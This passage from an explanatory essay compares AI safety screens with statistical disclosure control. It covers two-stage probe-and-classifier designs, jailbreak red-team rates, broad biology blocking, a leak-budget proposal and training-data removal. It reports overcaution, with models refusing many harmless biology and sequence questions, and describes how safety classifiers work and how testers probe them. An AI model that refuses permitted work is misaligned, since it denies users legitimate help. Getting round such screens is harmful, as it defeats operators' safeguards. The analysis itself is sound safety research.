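The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's question and another for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question and keeps checking as the model writes. An output checker similarly needs to know what a table describes before judging its numbers. The single classifier was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing power, so the team split the work into two stages.

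The final system starts with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing. For each token, it calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the *a*s are the model's internal values, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The software averages the scores of recent tokens, so one odd word can't stop an answer. In the paper's example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

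If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high probe score only sends the exchange to the second stage, so the probe can raise many false alarms without causing false refusals. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 500 for refusal. The two stages' scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so one stage can often correct the other's mistakes.

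The team measured security by having testers look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and drew out at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
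|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 2025 version added about 23% to the cost of running the model, so a version with 3.5% of that added cost would add less than 1%.

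The gain in security is less certain. The final system's rate is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If this system were no better than the older one, testers would find about 3.7 on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying and found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the main testing programme did find jailbreaks that worked broadly against the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

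The paper also reports that roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts recorded in earlier testing succeeded against the probe alone. That is a good result, but the people who made those attempts had no chance to adapt to the probe, as real attackers would.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version, but in their own comparison the older system's rate was only 0.073%. Most of the remaining refusals probably block harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare.

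These refusals don't affect all users equally either. If one exchange in 100 were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals were in those exchanges, the system would refuse 5% of them. The team found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Blocking nearly all of biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a much stricter screen, which blocked almost all biology questions. The company's tests had shown that the model could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Blocked questions usually went to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests AI models, measured a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the weaker model handled about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions.

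Anthropic blocks some harmless questions as a precaution and calls them a "safety margin". The ONS's threshold of ten also included a margin, but its researchers could ask for an exception.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts for comments and retraining the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Users should now get answers about symptoms and laboratory results, but the classifier still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

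Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't say how often. The benefit to ordinary users is therefore clear, but it's unclear whether the change lets more harmful requests through.

Even a simple catch rate can be hard to define. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three ordinary Claude models, rather than dedicated output screens, to screen biological sequences and recorded how often each refused to engage.

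| Model | Refused for toxins | Refused for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but it refused more than five times as many harmless sequences. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised a toxin, because the model may be avoiding the subject. The share of toxins caught differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as catches.

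### A budget for harmful knowledge

These screens judge whether an exchange looks harmful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes "information censorship", which limits how much harmful information a user gains over a whole series of answers.

Their measure starts with what the user believes. Suppose someone wants the answer to a dangerous question and thinks a certain harmful answer, *a*, is correct with probability p(before). After a series of exchanges with the model, the probability is p(after). The leak is

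leak = sum over all harmful answers *a* of p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

If a question has one harmful answer and a user's confidence in it rises from 10% to 90%, the leak is 0.9 × log 9, or about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only about 0.02, because the user still thinks the answer is very unlikely to be right. AI responses that make the user more confident in something harmless don't count as leaks, even if the user learns a lot from them.

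A system meets the limit if the expected leak, averaged over the answers it might give, is at most ε for every set of *k* questions and every user the operator has considered.

This resembles a privacy budget. If each answer can leak at most ε, then

total expected leak ≤ kε + an allowance for links between the answers

The allowance is zero if the answers are independent given what the user believed at the start, or if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. An operator that wanted a total of at most 1 over 20 answers could then allow 0.05 for each, just as a statistics office could divide its budget among 20 counts. Otherwise, linked answers can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, so the operator needs the allowance, which differential privacy does not require.

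Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that would meet the limit for a single answer. The system sometimes returns a blank reply instead of the model's answer, and it returns the real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest expected leak from any one answer)

or always, if this comes to more than 1. If the largest leak is 2 and ε is 0.05, users get a real answer only once in 40 tries. The mechanism can't tell good users from bad, so wherever the operator applies it, honest users also lose 97.5% of the value of the answers. The paper proves that any system with such a limit has a similar trade-off. The system can stay useful only as long as what honest users want to know differs from what would help an attacker. The captopril researchers would probably have done badly under it, because they needed to know how the venom worked.

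The mechanism also requires the operator to know the largest possible leak. For a published count, the corresponding number is never more than 1, but for text it is very hard to calculate. The operator would have to list the dangerous questions and their harmful answers, describe what every plausible attacker believes, and search all the questions they could ask. Checking sets of questions is harder still, because even 1,000 possible questions would form more than 8 trillion sets of five.

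This limit covers only the attacker beliefs that the operator thought to list, whereas differential privacy holds however much an attacker knows. If the list omits a well-informed beginner who lacks one crucial fact, the guarantee could be worthless against that person.

It is also unclear whose budget this would be. A privacy budget belongs to a dataset, so a statistics office can count every release against it, but a budget for harmful knowledge belongs to a person trying to learn something. As with query auditing, people with separate budgets could pool their answers, and a budget shared by everybody would soon run out.

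Glukhov and colleagues hope their work will change AI safety as differential privacy changed the study of privacy. For now, the idea seems more useful for measuring risk than for screening answers. A tester can learn something by comparing how often a user answers a dangerous question correctly before and after talking to a model, even without solving the worst case.

### Alternatives to refusal

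Statisticians often release a less detailed table instead of withholding the table entirely. The Department of Defense does something similar with secrets. For each classified item, its classification guides state how staff may refer to the subject in an unclassified document, or that they can't, so writers don't have to guess how much detail is safe.

AI operators could write such lines into their policies, and some already draw similar ones. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to allow general descriptions of cyberattacks and questions about historical flaws, but not help with writing malware. A general answer would serve most students and journalists well. But it is hard to decide how general an answer has to be, because an explanation has no cell count that the operator can use to check whether enough detail has been removed.

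Another option is to send the question to a weaker model. If harm depends on what an answer adds, a model that knows less can do less harm. Statistics offices do much the same when they publish a simplified file for anyone to download and keep the detailed records for approved researchers. Users get some answer at once, and Anthropic intends them to see that the model has been switched. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

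Passing risky questions to a weaker model works only while that model is safe enough to answer them, and that can change as models improve. Fable 5 passes biology questions to Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 also has classifiers, which may pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Switching also makes a model harder to evaluate. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

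Neither option protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't control how people run it. Developers can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that every downloaded copy has the same protection. Secure research environments do something similar when they remove names from their records.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it announced in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). It then tested how often different models could exploit real software flaws.

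| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. It also remains very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

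Moonshot's cuts probably had a limited effect because exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding of software as fixing one. A model can therefore work out much of what its developer removed, just as a reader can recover a suppressed count from the rest of a table. To prevent this, Moonshot might have had to remove ordinary programming material as well, which would have made the model much less useful. Leaving material out may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily derive, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, but a model that can search for information may still find whatever is public.

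Moonshot says it made the cuts so that its model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Judging by DeepSeek's score, Moonshot seems to have succeeded, at least on this test. But even without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model by less than five percentage points. If developers compare each model only with its rivals, and all of them accept a small step beyond the best open model of the day, the hacking ability that anyone can download keeps growing even though no single release adds much.
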